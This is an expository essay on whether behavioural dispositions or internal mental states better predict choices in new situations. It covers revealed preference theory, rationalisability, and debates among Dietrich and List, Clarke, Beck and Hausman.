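# Behavioural Dispositions and Internal States as Predictors of Choice in New Situations

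## Choices, preferences and what makes a situation new

Economists, psychologists and most people in daily life predict what someone will choose from what that person has chosen before. They usually do this by working out the person's preferences, on the assumption that people choose what they prefer. Scholars disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists about preference hold that it is only a pattern or disposition in choice, so "she prefers tea to coffee" means that she takes tea, or would take it, when she can have either. Mentalists hold that a preference is a real internal state that helps to cause the choice, and that it can be studied in other ways than by watching people choose. The disagreement bears on the practical problem of predicting an agent's choices in situations where nobody has yet observed it. The problem is the same whether the agent is a person, an animal or a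 neural network trained to act.

A woman eats lunch in the same canteen every day, and a co-worker has noted what she took. She took curry when the canteen offered curry and pasta, and pasta when it offered pasta and soup. Tomorrow the canteen will offer curry and soup, add a ramen she has never seen, or serve the usual dishes under new names. The co-worker cannot be sure from the notes alone what she will take, because none of these menus is in them.

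A *choice context* is the set of available options and the circumstances of the choice, such as who is watching or how a menu describes the dishes. A *choice function* is a rule that gives the option the agent chooses in each choice context, or several options if they are tied. The co-worker doesn't have the woman's full choice function, only a *choice record*, which is the finite set of her choices observed so far. He wants to know what she will do in a *new situation*, meaning any choice context outside that record.

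### From choices to a ranking

A *preference relation* compares options two at a time, where x ≽ y means that the agent finds x at least as good as y. The relation is an ordering, or ranking, if it compares every pair of options and is transitive, meaning that x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. A *utility function* expresses a ranking in numbers, with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. In choices without risk, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choices as utilities of 100, 2 and 1.

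A preference relation *rationalises* a choice function C if, in every context K, the agent chooses exactly the options that are at least as good as everything else on offer:

C(K) = {x in K : x ≽ y for every y in K}.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, illustrate this with an apple, a banana and a coconut. There are seven possible baskets, counting those with a single fruit. Their agent takes the apple from every basket that has one, the banana from the basket with only a banana and a coconut, and the only fruit from each of the other two baskets. The ranking apple, banana, coconut rationalises all seven choices.

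If one choice changes, so that the agent still takes the apple from the full basket but takes the banana when only the apple and banana are on offer, no preference relation fits. Choosing the apple from the full basket requires it to be at least as good as the banana, so the apple would also have to be among the fruits chosen from the smaller basket, and it is not. An agent who takes exactly one fruit each time can choose from the four baskets with more than one fruit in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways, and preference relations rationalise only six of them. Dietrich and List welcome this because it means that observation can refute the claim that someone chooses by a preference relation, at least once the set of options is fixed.

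The general test is a consistency axiom called Revelation Coherence. Dietrich and List credit Richter (1971) with proving that a preference relation rationalises a choice function if and only if the function satisfies this axiom. It requires an option x to be among those chosen in a context if, for every option y in that context, the agent has chosen x in some context where y was available. In the failed example, the agent chose the apple from the full basket while the banana was available, so the apple should be among the choices from the smaller basket.

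Revelation Coherence does not guarantee transitivity, so choices that satisfy it may not yield a prediction for a new menu. Suppose an agent has been observed choosing only from the three two-fruit baskets, and took the apple over the banana, the banana over the coconut, and the coconut over the apple. A cyclic preference relation rationalises these choices, but it yields no prediction for the basket with all three fruits, because no fruit is at least as good as both of the others. Economists usually impose a stronger condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Hands describes the idea in *The Road to Rationalization*, someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. If the choice function covers every menu of two or three options, this condition guarantees a complete and transitive ranking.

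### Fitting is not yet predicting

A forecaster who knows the choices from all seven baskets learns nothing new about the agent by working out the ranking, because the choices and the ranking can each be derived from the other. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, make the general point that preference orderings and choice functions correspond one to one for an agent whose choices are perfectly well-behaved and involve no risk. If the woman meets an old menu again, and assuming she has not changed, the co-worker can look up her choice in his notes and doesn't need the ranking.

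Choice theorists can miss this because they use the choice function to represent both the choices they have observed and the choices they want to predict. An astronomer who calculates the next eclipse from past orbits keeps observation and prediction separate. Dietrich and List use the word "postdicting" for fitting a preference relation to a complete choice function and then deriving the same choices from it.

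Restating choices as a ranking is still useful because a ten-line ranking of ten dishes covers the choices from all 1,023 possible menus. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Paul Samuelson compared this kind of description with one from physics. Physicists find it useful to say that a ball rolls down a slope "as if to minimize the integral of action" because they are looking for predictable regularities, and the description doesn't require the ball to have a goal.

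A preference ranking makes predictions when it is applied to menus that have not been observed. The co-worker has seen her choose curry over pasta and pasta over soup. If a single transitive ranking governs all her lunches, she will choose curry over soup, and will also choose curry when all three are available. Both predictions go beyond the recorded choices by assuming that the ranking that fits the observed menus also fits the unobserved ones. How safe that assumption is depends on what has changed.

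### Five ways for a situation to be new

The easiest case is a new combination of familiar options, such as curry and soup. A bare ranking then predicts that the person will choose the highest-ranked dish available. According to Dietrich and List, this is the only kind of new situation in which a bare ranking gives a definite forecast. The forecast can still fail, because it assumes that a dish's rank does not depend on which other dishes are available. Some shoppers choose a banana that is larger than the average in its batch, so they would accept the same banana in one batch and reject it in another. Psychologists have also documented an "attraction effect", in which adding an option that is plainly worse than an existing one makes people more likely to choose the existing one. Adding a second, worse curry to the menu could therefore raise orders for the first, which a ranking of the old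 dishes would not predict.

The ranking is little help in predicting choices that involve an option the agent has never met. Ramen could go above curry, below soup or into either of the gaps between, and the record does not favour any of the four places. If the woman chooses by a ranking, she will take either the ramen or the best of the old dishes, so with all four on offer the forecaster can still rule out pasta and soup. Dietrich and List attribute the difficulty to how little information the classical theory starts from, and they propose ranking bundles of properties, which new options may share with old ones.

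Sometimes the options stay the same but the agent's information changes. The woman hears that the cook has reheated yesterday's curry. Her habit of choosing curry over pasta reflected both how much she likes fresh curry and her belief that the curry was fresh. A ranking of dishes does not separate the two, so the forecaster needs utilities for outcomes and probabilities for states of the world. The standard model scores each option a by its expected utility, Σ p(s) × u(a, s), where p(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s and u(a, s) is the utility of what a leads to in that state. News changes p but not u. In Dietrich and List's example, Franz goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that there is coffee there and none in his office. If he learned that a colleague had just made a pot, he would presumably stay in the office, with his taste for coffee unchanged. A ranking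 of "go to Starbucks" above "stay in the office" does not show how this news would change his choice.

Predictions from preferences fail in a different way when the same options are described differently. A ranking of the options still implies the same choice, but that prediction is often false. In framing experiments that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, participants reversed their choices between the same two options after a slight change of wording that was meant to keep the information the same. Changing the default can also greatly change what people do, as when an insurance scheme moves from "opt in" to "opt out". Dietrich and List count both effects among the choices that no preference relation over the options can rationalise, unless the options are redescribed in a complicated way.

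Finally, the consequences of an option may change. The canteen moves the curry to a counter with a twenty-minute queue, and the woman knows it. (If she did not know, she would walk to the counter as usual, so a change in consequences must be distinguished from a change in information.) The forecast now depends on whether her ranking is of acts or outcomes. A ranking of acts such as "order the curry" gives the same forecast as before, because it does not take the queue into account. If she ranks outcomes instead, "curry after a twenty-minute wait" is an option she has never met, and it has no place in the ranking.

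As the last case shows, the forecaster has to choose in all five how finely to describe the options. Dietrich and List imagine a professor who votes for a university reform when the dean and president have followed the proper procedure, and against it when they have not, though the reform and its effects would be the same either way. No ranking of "reform" and "no reform" fits both votes, but a ranking does fit if the options become "reform after a fair procedure", "reform after a breach" and so on. If each option's description includes the whole context, no option appears in two contexts, so no two choices can conflict and some ranking always fits. But every option in a new context is then itself new, and the ranking predicts nothing there. Coarser descriptions allow forecasts in new contexts, though these may turn out false. The forecaster has to settle on an intermediate level of detail,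 which the ranking does not determine.

### Three questions inside one

People who ask whether behaviour or mental states predict choice better are usually asking three questions. The first is whether the predictor uses only choices as evidence or also other information, such as brain recordings or people's own accounts of their reasons. The second is what form the predictor takes. It may be a flat mapping, which maps features of the context directly to a choice, or a latent-preference model, which predicts choices through unobserved quantities such as utilities and beliefs. The third is what preferences are, which behaviourists and mentalists disagree about.

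The questions have become entangled partly because of how economics developed. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands 2007) sets out the standard account and then disputes it. On that account, economists of the 1870s understood utility as felt pleasure, known by introspection, and their successors dropped that idea when introspection stopped counting as scientific observation. In 1938 Samuelson complained that even the ranking-based theory that replaced it showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to build the theory of the consumer on observable choices. By 1947, according to lecture notes by Isaac, he had softened and allowed that approaches based on choices and on preferences could complement each other. By 1948 he was writing of "revealed preference". Hands himself thinks that economists never objected to psychology as such, only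 to the kind that psychologists were offering.

Dietrich and List, who defend mentalism, separate two claims that the phrase "revealed preference" tends to merge. The first is that economists may use only choices as evidence, and the second is that economic theories describe nothing real beyond choices. The second does not follow from the first. Similarly, an archaeologist whose only evidence is pots and pans can still have a theory about how people lived.

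Their example, borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen, shows how much the three questions differ. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples is consistent with both choices, but two predictors are. One is a simple rule that he takes the second-largest apple. The other is a latent-preference model, on which he likes bigger apples, dislikes looking greedy, and believes that his hosts are watching. Both fit everything observed so far, but they give different predictions for what he will do at home, alone with the same three apples. The rule predicts that he will take the medium apple, and the model predicts the large one. In the story, he does take larger apples at home.

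So the model predicts better, using only choices as evidence. Its success does not show that the guest's liking for big apples is an internal state. A mentalist will take the model as a description of what causes his choices, while a behaviourist can accept all its forecasts and treat it as a compact summary of what he would do in company and alone. Other kinds of evidence would not require a model to include beliefs or preferences. A forecaster could ask a hundred guests why they chose as they did, or scan their brains, and then fit a flat mapping from the answers or scans to the next apple taken.

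## Preference as a disposition to choose

Behaviourists differ over which choices make up a preference. The strictest version counts only actual choices. On this view, the woman in the canteen prefers curry to pasta because she has taken curry when both were on offer, which anyone with the notes can check. But she has never been offered curry and soup together. If preferring curry to soup means having chosen curry over soup, she has no preference between them until the canteen serves both. If it means never having chosen soup while curry was on offer, she already prefers curry to soup and, by the same reasoning, soup to curry. A preference made up of past choices also implies nothing about the next choice, so it cannot help a forecaster.

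A more permissive version adds the choices an agent would make in situations that may never arise. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke (2016) defines a technical sense of preference in which Eve weakly prefers x to y if and only if, in at least one circumstance, she would choose to receive x for certain when y was also on the menu. Suppose she would take lobster from any menu that has it, and steak from a menu of steak and salad. Then she ranks lobster above steak and steak above salad, even if no restaurant ever shows her these menus. Clarke excludes circumstances that are "too farfetched", meaning those in which Eve's preferences in the everyday sense would differ from her current ones. He accepts that this exclusion stops the definition from reducing preferences to choices, because applying it requires the everyday notion of preference.

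Other behaviourists treat preference as a disposition, a property that the agent has now and keeps between choices. The article *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* uses this reading. It helps with prediction because a past choice is evidence about a later one if the disposition behind both lasts.

None of these versions has to be a theory of the mind in general. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that an economist can mean her state of mind when she tells a waiter she prefers red wine, and use the same word at work to mean a pattern of choices.

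### How dispositions work

When something strikes a fragile glass and it breaks, the blow is the *stimulus condition* and the breaking is the *manifestation*. On the simplest analysis, an object has a disposition when it would produce the manifestation if the stimulus occurred, so a glass can be fragile while it stands untouched in a cupboard. For the woman's preference for curry over soup, the stimulus is a choice that includes both, and the manifestation is her taking the curry.

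Solubility in water is a *one-track* disposition, with one kind of stimulus and one kind of manifestation. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), warned against treating it as the model for all dispositions. Hardness is *many-track*, because a hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Ryle thought that most of the interesting dispositions of people were also many-track. For example, someone who likes spicy food may order curry, add chilli to her soup or walk further to a Thai restaurant. A behaviourist who considers only choices can count all of these as manifestations of the liking, but not her disappointment when the curry runs out.

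Many-track dispositions are more useful to a forecaster because behaviour on one track is evidence about another. If the co-worker has seen the woman put chilli in her soup, he has some reason to expect her to try a spicy ramen. But he is assuming that she is disposed to do both, and she might add chilli only because the canteen's soup is bland.

Interfering factors complicate the simple analysis. A glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile, even though it does not break when dropped. Philosophers therefore usually add a proviso and say that a fragile glass breaks when struck if nothing interferes. The link between preference and choice needs a similar proviso. Clarke imagines a consumer, Adam, who strongly and stably prefers films to kitchenware but sometimes compulsively buys kitchenware that he has no use for and gets no pleasure from. Adam also makes mistakes when he is tired or stressed.

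A behaviourist can treat Adam's compulsion in two ways. She can say that he prefers films, other things being equal, but then she has to specify what counts as interference. That is hard to do without some idea of what he would have bought otherwise and why that purchase counts as his preference. Or she can include the compulsion in the disposition and say that Adam is disposed to rent films on most days and to buy kitchenware during a bout of compulsion. This describes him completely but no longer gives a single ranking of films and kitchenware. A forecaster who wants to know what Adam will do on Saturday needs the complete description, because the ranking holds only when nothing interferes, and the forecaster can't work out from it whether something will interfere that day.

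A disposition normally has a *causal basis*. The bonds between its molecules make a glass fragile, and a different structure makes a biscuit fragile. A behaviourist can accept that something in the brain makes a person disposed to choose curry, and denies only that "preference" is a name for it. The causal basis still matters to a forecaster, because someone who understands the structure of a glass may be able to work out how it will behave at an untested temperature.

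### The argument for mindless economics

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, defends a version of behaviourism that Dietrich and List describe as particularly radical. It responds to behavioural economics, which brings psychology into economic models, and to neuroeconomics, which adds brain measurements. Gul and Pesendorfer objected to using such research to test economic models. The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes that they did not deny it could be useful in other ways, for example as inspiration for models.

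Clarke sets out a package of positivist doctrines and cites Gul and Pesendorfer as economists who champion nearly all of it. The part that matters here is an argument with three premises:

- Economics aims to explain choices by external circumstances such as prices, taxes and the resources available.
- An economic model that mentions preferences therefore makes claims only about what people choose in given circumstances, and its psychological vocabulary is shorthand.
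- The only way to test a hypothesis is to check the observations that it implies.

If a preference is a disposition to choose, only people's choices and the circumstances in which they make them can count for or against an economic model. If brain scans showed that nothing in the brain resembles a utility calculation, that would not be evidence against a model that fits people's purchases.

Part of Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is clearly right. A post on the economics website Econlib (2006) compares that part to the observation that no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, because the two are about different things. But the post also criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to making economics separate from psychology by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, disputes their picture of economics, arguing that standard economic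 theory has content that no general choice procedure can reveal and that economists already make meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

Clarke accepts the second premise, thinks the first overstated and rejects the third. His counterexample involves cans of Coke and Pepsi. Researchers spend a year offering a man called Conor pairs of bundles, each with some number x of Cokes and y of Pepsis. They find that he always picks the bundle with the higher score on the formula

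a × ln(x) + (1 − a) × ln(y),

where a is 2/3 for Conor. The same formula fits the other 19 people in the experiment, with a equal to 1/4 for Rose, 1/2 for Helen and so on. Coke's chief economist would like to know how a varies among all American soft-drink consumers, but a year-long experiment on a thousand people costs too much. Luckily, the researchers have found that a person's skin response while drinking a Coke is an excellent predictor of his or her a. So they measure the skin responses of a thousand people instead, and use these to improve the estimate.

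The economist's model describes only what people would choose. It makes no claims about their psychology or physiology and implies nothing about their skin, but skin measurements can still support or undermine it, so the third premise is false. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that choices remain the final test, because the researchers learned what skin responses indicate by comparing them with choices. That seems right for this example, but it is a much weaker claim than the original one, because it lets a forecaster use any measurement that has correlated with choice in the past.

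### What the later defenders add

Clarke's contribution is to separate what a model claims from what counts as evidence for it. He compares a model to a road map, where a blue line between London and Bristol means that a motorway connects the cities, not that motorways are blue lines. Similarly, an economist can use "Eve prefers lobster" as shorthand for a claim about Eve's choices without holding that preferences in the everyday sense are patterns of choice. Clarke thinks this shorthand is worth using because a model can be wrong about someone's mind and still roughly right about his purchases. For example, a model that exaggerates Adam's liking for kitchenware may predict his monthly spending quite well, because the exaggeration makes up for the compulsion the model leaves out. Clarke would accept that model as a description of Adam's choices but not of his psychology.

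Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists have to take account of belief by describing the options partly as the agent sees them, though the preferences among those options can still be behavioural. Beck credits her with identifying three advantages of treating the mind as a black box. This approach keeps a clear boundary between economics and psychology, suits economists who distrust particular theories of mental processes, and lets one theory cover agents who decide in different ways. The third advantage appeals to someone who wants to predict the choices of shoppers, firms and animals with the same tools, but it does not show that the predictions will be good.

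Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers two objections to explaining choices by revealed preferences. The first is that "she chose curry because she prefers curry" explains nothing if preferring curry just is choosing it. The second is that a good theory should cite causes, other things being equal, and revealed preference theory does not. Some behaviourists, such as the economist Ken Binmore, avoid the second objection by saying that they aim only to forecast. Vredenburgh instead rejects the view of explanation that both objections assume. She recommends a unificationist account, on which a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few general patterns. On this account, a short preference ranking that covers a thousand choices can explain them without naming a cause.

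These defences make behaviourism more tenable as a view about what economists mean by "preference", but they leave open how to infer unobserved choices from observed ones.

### The disposition and the record

An agent's full disposition can be defined as her complete choice function, including her choices when she is tired, misinformed or acting under a compulsion. Anyone who knew it could predict her choices perfectly, but only because it already includes her future choices. A real forecaster has only the record of her past choices, and many other dispositions she might have had imply the same record.

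Even in a small case, many dispositions can fit the same record of choices. Suppose a woman chooses only between coffee and tea, and her choice contexts differ in five yes-or-no features, such as whether it is morning or whether she has a sore throat. That makes 2⁵ = 32 contexts. An observer who has seen her choose in ten of them has no direct evidence about the other 22. She could choose either drink in each, so 2²² = 4,194,304 possible dispositions fit the record. In any one of the unobserved contexts, exactly half of these dispositions yield coffee and half yield tea. Observing more contexts reduces the number of candidates, but those left still split evenly in every context not yet observed.

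Any prediction therefore needs a *rule of extrapolation*, which favours some of the dispositions that fit the record over others. In a passage that Beck quotes, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe economists' usual rule. Economists start with a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, estimate the parameters from the menus they have observed, and assume that the agent maximises the resulting function on all other menus.

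Conor's formula is an example, with a as the parameter. If he is offered a choice between four cans of each drink and nine Cokes with one Pepsi, the balanced bundle scores ln(4), about 1.39, and the Coke-heavy bundle scores (2/3) × ln(9), about 1.46, so the formula predicts that he will take the Coke-heavy bundle. Helen's a is 1/2, which lowers the Coke-heavy bundle's score to 1.10, so the formula predicts that she will take the balanced one. These predictions are definite even if the researchers never offered this pair.

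The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so the formula ranks any bundle without Pepsi below every bundle that contains both drinks. It predicts that Conor will choose one can of each over a hundred Cokes and no Pepsi, which is hard to believe. If the economist adds 0.01 to each number of cans before taking logarithms, the scores of bundles with at least one can of each drink hardly change, but the formula now ranks the hundred Cokes well above one can of each. A year of choices among mixed bundles would give her almost no reason to favour either formula, yet the two make opposite predictions when one drink is missing. Clarke makes a related point about a model of Adam that describes him well for the bundles he can realistically buy but badly for minuscule or enormous ones.

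Knowing what someone would now choose from every menu is not enough to predict what she will choose after her tastes change. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (Clarke, 2020) gives a model in which Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song. She can also take one of two gambles on a playing card, which she thinks has a 25 per cent chance of being a diamond. The first plays Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The second reverses the songs and has an expected utility of 85. She therefore ranks certain Aerosmith first, then the first gamble, the second gamble and certain Beyoncé. On one version of the model, this ranking would be reversed if Eve had spent her time with people who listen to Beyoncé. Clarke calls this the plasticity of her choice dispositions,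 and testing her current choices from every menu would not reveal it.

### What could justify the rule

Behaviourists can appeal to several familiar standards for choosing a rule of extrapolation. The coffee drinker is a good test of these standards, because Thoma has described a version of her case and Beck uses it against behaviourism. She drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes its taste, and tea on the day of an important meeting because she wants to stay calm. Suppose an observer has seen her take coffee on each of twenty ordinary mornings, and tomorrow she has an important meeting. Both "she always takes coffee" and "she takes coffee, except before important meetings, when she takes tea" fit these observations.

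Choosing the simplest rule means choosing the one without the exception, which gives the wrong answer. One failure does not discredit a standard that may do well on average. But the behaviourist needs a reason to expect simple rules to hold of people, and how simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it. "She always takes the drink that suits her day" is as short as "she always takes coffee" and fits the same twenty mornings, but it predicts tea. The observer could object that "suits her day" is vague and hides complexity. He would then need a principled way to decide which descriptions of drinks are basic, and her choices so far do not provide one.

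The persistence of dispositions isn't enough to predict what the woman will drink before an important meeting. Her disposition tomorrow is the one she has had all along, since she would have taken tea on any of the twenty mornings if an important meeting had been coming up. This stability supports the forecast that she will take coffee on the next ordinary morning. To forecast coffee before a meeting, the behaviourist must also assume that meetings make no difference to her, which he doesn't know.

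Unification supports predictions better when the record is wider. Suppose the observer also knows that she took tea before an exam and a driving test, and refused wine on the evening before a job interview. The pattern that she avoids drinks that might affect her when she has to perform well now covers more of her behaviour than "always coffee" does, and it predicts tea tomorrow. The observer has used only choices and circumstances, but he has grouped exams, interviews and meetings together as occasions for performing well, and the forecast depends on whether she responds to them in the same way. With only the twenty mornings to go on, unification gives no more support for tea than simplicity did. Vredenburgh's argument concerns how a pattern can explain the choices it covers. Whether the pattern extends to further choices is a separate question, and she did not offer unification as a guarantee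 of prediction.

A behaviourist can give a better answer by checking how well the rule has predicted choices in the past. An observer can look at other coffee drinkers whom he first saw only on ordinary days, and count how many changed their drink before an important meeting. If most of them did, he should expect tea. This is ordinary induction from choices and requires no view about anyone's internal states. It also supports Conor's formula, since a formula that fits twenty people is a reasonable first guess for the twenty-first. But the method needs past cases of similar agents facing the same kind of change, so it can't be used when the situation is new to everyone or the agent is quite unlike those already studied.

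### Beck's critique and the replies open to a behaviourist

Beck argues in *Ergo* that the recent defences fail. He first denies that Thoma's black-box advantages favour behaviourism. On a functionalist view, a preference is whatever internal state plays a certain causal role, and theorists need not know what that state consists of or how it works in detail. So a functionalist can also keep economics apart from neuroscience and apply one theory to very different agents. Beck seems right about this, and if so, the advantages give no reason to choose between the two views.

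Beck's use of the coffee case is less convincing. If an economist has seen the woman only on ordinary mornings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea describes her actual choices perfectly well. But it is false as a claim about the mechanism that produces those choices, because that mechanism responds to meetings. Beck concludes that an economist who takes preferences to be internal states makes a substantial claim about causes, by ruling out some of the mechanisms that could produce a set of choices, and that a behaviourist gives up the ability to make such a claim.

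The argument works against the strict version, which counts only actual choices. A behaviourist who includes hypothetical choices can also say, without mentioning a mechanism, that the utility function is false because the woman would choose tea before a meeting. This behaviourist loses the kind of causal explanation that Beck wants, but the two sides would agree about which forecast is wrong.

Beck's argument about causation starts from an axiom of expected utility theory, under which someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss that may win her a coffee to one that may win her a tea. Economists often take one of these preferences to determine the other. If preferences are just choices, Beck argues, the choice between the drinks would have to cause the choice between the coin tosses. But if only the first choice were changed, so that her hand closed on the tea while everything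 that normally produces her choices stayed the same, she would presumably still pick the coin toss for coffee. The two choices go together because they have a common cause inside her.

A defender can reply that she identifies preferences with dispositions and never claimed that one choice causes another. Changing a disposition requires changing its causal basis, which would change both choices. Beck anticipates a reply like this and asks how the resulting view differs from functionalism. It may differ very little. In his 2020 article, Clarke denies that a sharp line separates mentalism from its behavioural rival. He argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to claims about input and output unless functionalists restrict which internal states count as genuine variables, and that such restrictions commit them to risky claims about the brain. If he is right, a behaviourist and a functionalist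 can attribute the same disposition to the coffee drinker and make the same forecasts.

The objection most relevant to prediction uses an example that Beck borrows from Francesco Guala, a philosopher who takes preferences to be dispositions that can have different causal bases. Two neighbours, Tony and Vince, do not contribute to the Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give anything and is sorry that the fair will not take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. Their choices have been identical so far, but if the other neighbours start contributing next year, Tony will probably join in and Vince will not.

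A behaviourist can easily account for this difference by saying that the two men have different dispositions. She could even say that Tony gives only in contexts where he expects others to give. Beck replies that this brings back the psychological states that behaviourists wanted to avoid. He also asks why Tony's regret should count as evidence about what Tony will do next year. A mentalist can answer that the regret is evidence about what determines Tony's preference. A behaviourist can use regret as Clarke's researchers used skin responses, provided that people who voiced regret in the past went on to contribute once their neighbours did. She needs those past cases to make the forecast. A mentalist can make it without them by assuming that Tony's regret and his refusal to give have a common source, but the forecast will be only as good as that assumption.

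## Preference as an internal state

If mentalists are right that preferences are internal states, a forecaster can use more than a record of what the woman in the canteen has had for lunch. Her complaints about the soup may also be evidence of what she prefers. But he also has to accept the larger claim that she has such a state, and mentalists have to explain what kind of state a preference is and why anyone should believe that people have them.

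### Hausman's total evaluations

Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations". He reaches this view by asking what preferences would have to be like for economists' assumptions about them to have any chance of being true. Economists assume that a person can rank any two alternatives and that her ranking is transitive, does not vary with the context, stays much the same over the forecast period, and determines what she chooses among the options she knows she can have. Hausman thinks real people meet these standards only roughly and in favourable cases.

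Preferences are *comparative* because they rank alternatives, whereas someone can want curry without comparing it with anything. They are *subjective* because they rank the alternatives as the chooser understands them. They are *evaluations* because they are closer to judgements than to feelings, as Lehtinen (2013) puts it in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, a review of the book. They are *total* because they take in everything that bears on the choice except the person's beliefs and constraints.

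The word "total" has caused the most dispute. Suppose the woman likes curry best but takes the soup because she has promised her doctor to eat less salt. In everyday speech she might say she would have preferred the curry, but for Hausman her ranking already takes the promise into account, so she prefers the soup. Amartya Sen describes lowering the blind on an aeroplane so that the passenger beside him could play a silly computer game, and he treats this as a choice made out of commitment, against his own preferences. Hausman replies that Sen most prefers to lower the blind, given the rules of courtesy he accepts. Lehtinen finds this implausible as a description of Sen, though he agrees that the payoffs in game theory should include everything that motivates the players.

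Because total preferences already combine promises and tastes, a forecaster who knows someone's ranking, beliefs and constraints doesn't need a further theory of when promises override tastes. But the ranking doesn't show the separate considerations behind it. In Sen's example, he lowers a blind so that another passenger can play a game. He would presumably raise it again if the passenger put the game away, which a forecaster couldn't infer from a ranking with "lower the blind" at the top. Hausman accepts that economists also need to study how people form their preferences.

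Hausman's account has a clearer advantage where people care about outcomes they cannot choose. A voter chooses how to vote but not who wins. Her past votes help predict how she will vote between two new candidates only to the extent that they are evidence of which policies and personalities she favours. A behaviourist could define those preferences by what she would choose if the result were up to her. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction of a choice, and that anyone who makes that prediction must already attribute to the voter some disposition that depends on her beliefs.

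Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that preferences in economics do not need an explicit definition of this kind. He also reads Hausman as committed to the view that people form preferences by weighing many separate considerations, a view psychologists have given good reasons to doubt. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends his account but denies that it requires any such calculation. By calling a preference an evaluation, he means only that it is a ranking that influences choices, and it may rest on a whim.

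This makes the account easier to believe but less distinctive, since a behaviourist who counts dispositions can also offer a ranking. The remaining difference is the word "influences". For Gilbert Ryle, brittleness is only the fact that a glass breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Hausman needs a preference to be a cause, so he must have a reason to think that something inside the chooser corresponds to it.

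### The comparison with electrons

Dietrich and List offer such a reason by comparing preferences to electrons. Physicists cannot see electrons, but they can see the trails of condensed water vapour that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, and they believe in electrons because their best theories of such observations require them. Dietrich and List think we should believe in preferences for the same reason.

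Their argument uses the notion of a theory's *ontological commitments*, which are roughly the things that must exist if the theory is true. To make this exact, they define a *model* of a theory as an interpretation on which all its sentences come out true. They set aside the models that are too remote from what scientists have in mind, and count as a commitment whatever appears in all the others. In this sense, the standard theory of particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. The argument then runs:

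- Our best theories of economic decision-making are committed to some relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
- In any normal science, researchers should provisionally treat something as real if their best theories are committed to it, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
- Economics is a normal science.
- Economists should therefore provisionally treat these relations or functions as corresponding to something real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

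The first premise is true on the technical definition, but it does not establish the mentalist's claim that preferences are mental states. Every model of standard choice theory contains a relation that ranks, say, curry above soup. The formal theory requires only that this relation match the agent's choices, and a set of facts about what she would choose can meet that requirement as well as a state of her mind can.

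Dietrich and List anticipate the objection that the preference relation might correspond to something real but not mental. They reply that preferences motivate action, as beliefs represent the world, and that playing such a role is a sign of being a mental state. The weakest point of this argument seems to be its assumption that preferences have a causal role. To motivate an action is to help cause it, but the formal theory requires only that the relation and the choices agree.

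Whether we can infer that something exists because our best theory refers to it also depends on what kind of success the theory has had. A theory is *empirically adequate* if everything it implies about observable things is true. Dietrich and List stress that a true theory must also be right about what nobody can observe. Newtonian physics fits the motions of the planets very well, but it includes a gravitational force that general relativity replaces with the curvature of space and time. Even when physicists trusted the theory that posited the Higgs boson, they kept looking for the particle.

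Dietrich and List protect their argument from such cases with the words "provisionally" and "unless they have independent reasons to doubt". These qualifications make the conclusion modest, and economics offers plenty of reasons for doubt. Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiments, for example, are hard to reconcile with a single stable ranking. Dietrich and List can answer that the psychological theories proposed as replacements also contain preferences. Many of them do, but this is less clear for *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's theory that people settle for an option that is good enough. Dietrich and List accept satisficing as a legitimate contender. If it turned out to be the best theory, their argument would support the reality of people's standards for "good enough" rather than of a complete ranking.

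Hausman's *Problems with Realism in Economics* (1998) makes the existence of the things a theory postulates depend on whether anyone can gain knowledge of them. Electrons do well on this test because they leave traces in many kinds of instrument. The comparable question about preferences is whether evidence other than choices points to the same states. Hausman thinks the comparison with electrons is misplaced because he regards beliefs and desires as part of commonsense reality, like tables and chairs. Dietrich and List agree that beliefs and desires are real but think that convincing a sceptic takes more argument.

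For a forecaster, whether preferences exist matters less than whether models that accurately describe the mind predict choices better. Dietrich and List use the decision theorist Peter Wakker's distinction between *paramorphic* models, which describe choices correctly but not the processes behind them, and *homeomorphic* models, which describe both correctly. Wakker grants that a paramorphic model is good enough for a limited range of choices fixed in advance, but he expects homeomorphic models to do better in applications nobody has yet foreseen. This is plausible, but only experiments can show whether it is true.

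### Why not go straight to the brain?

The most radical neuroeconomists hope to skip psychology and explain choices by the brain processes that produce them, which may seem natural if preferences are inside people's heads. Dietrich and List reject this idea. They accept that physical facts fix all the facts about minds, a relation that philosophers call *supervenience*, but deny that the best explanation of a choice must therefore be a physical one.

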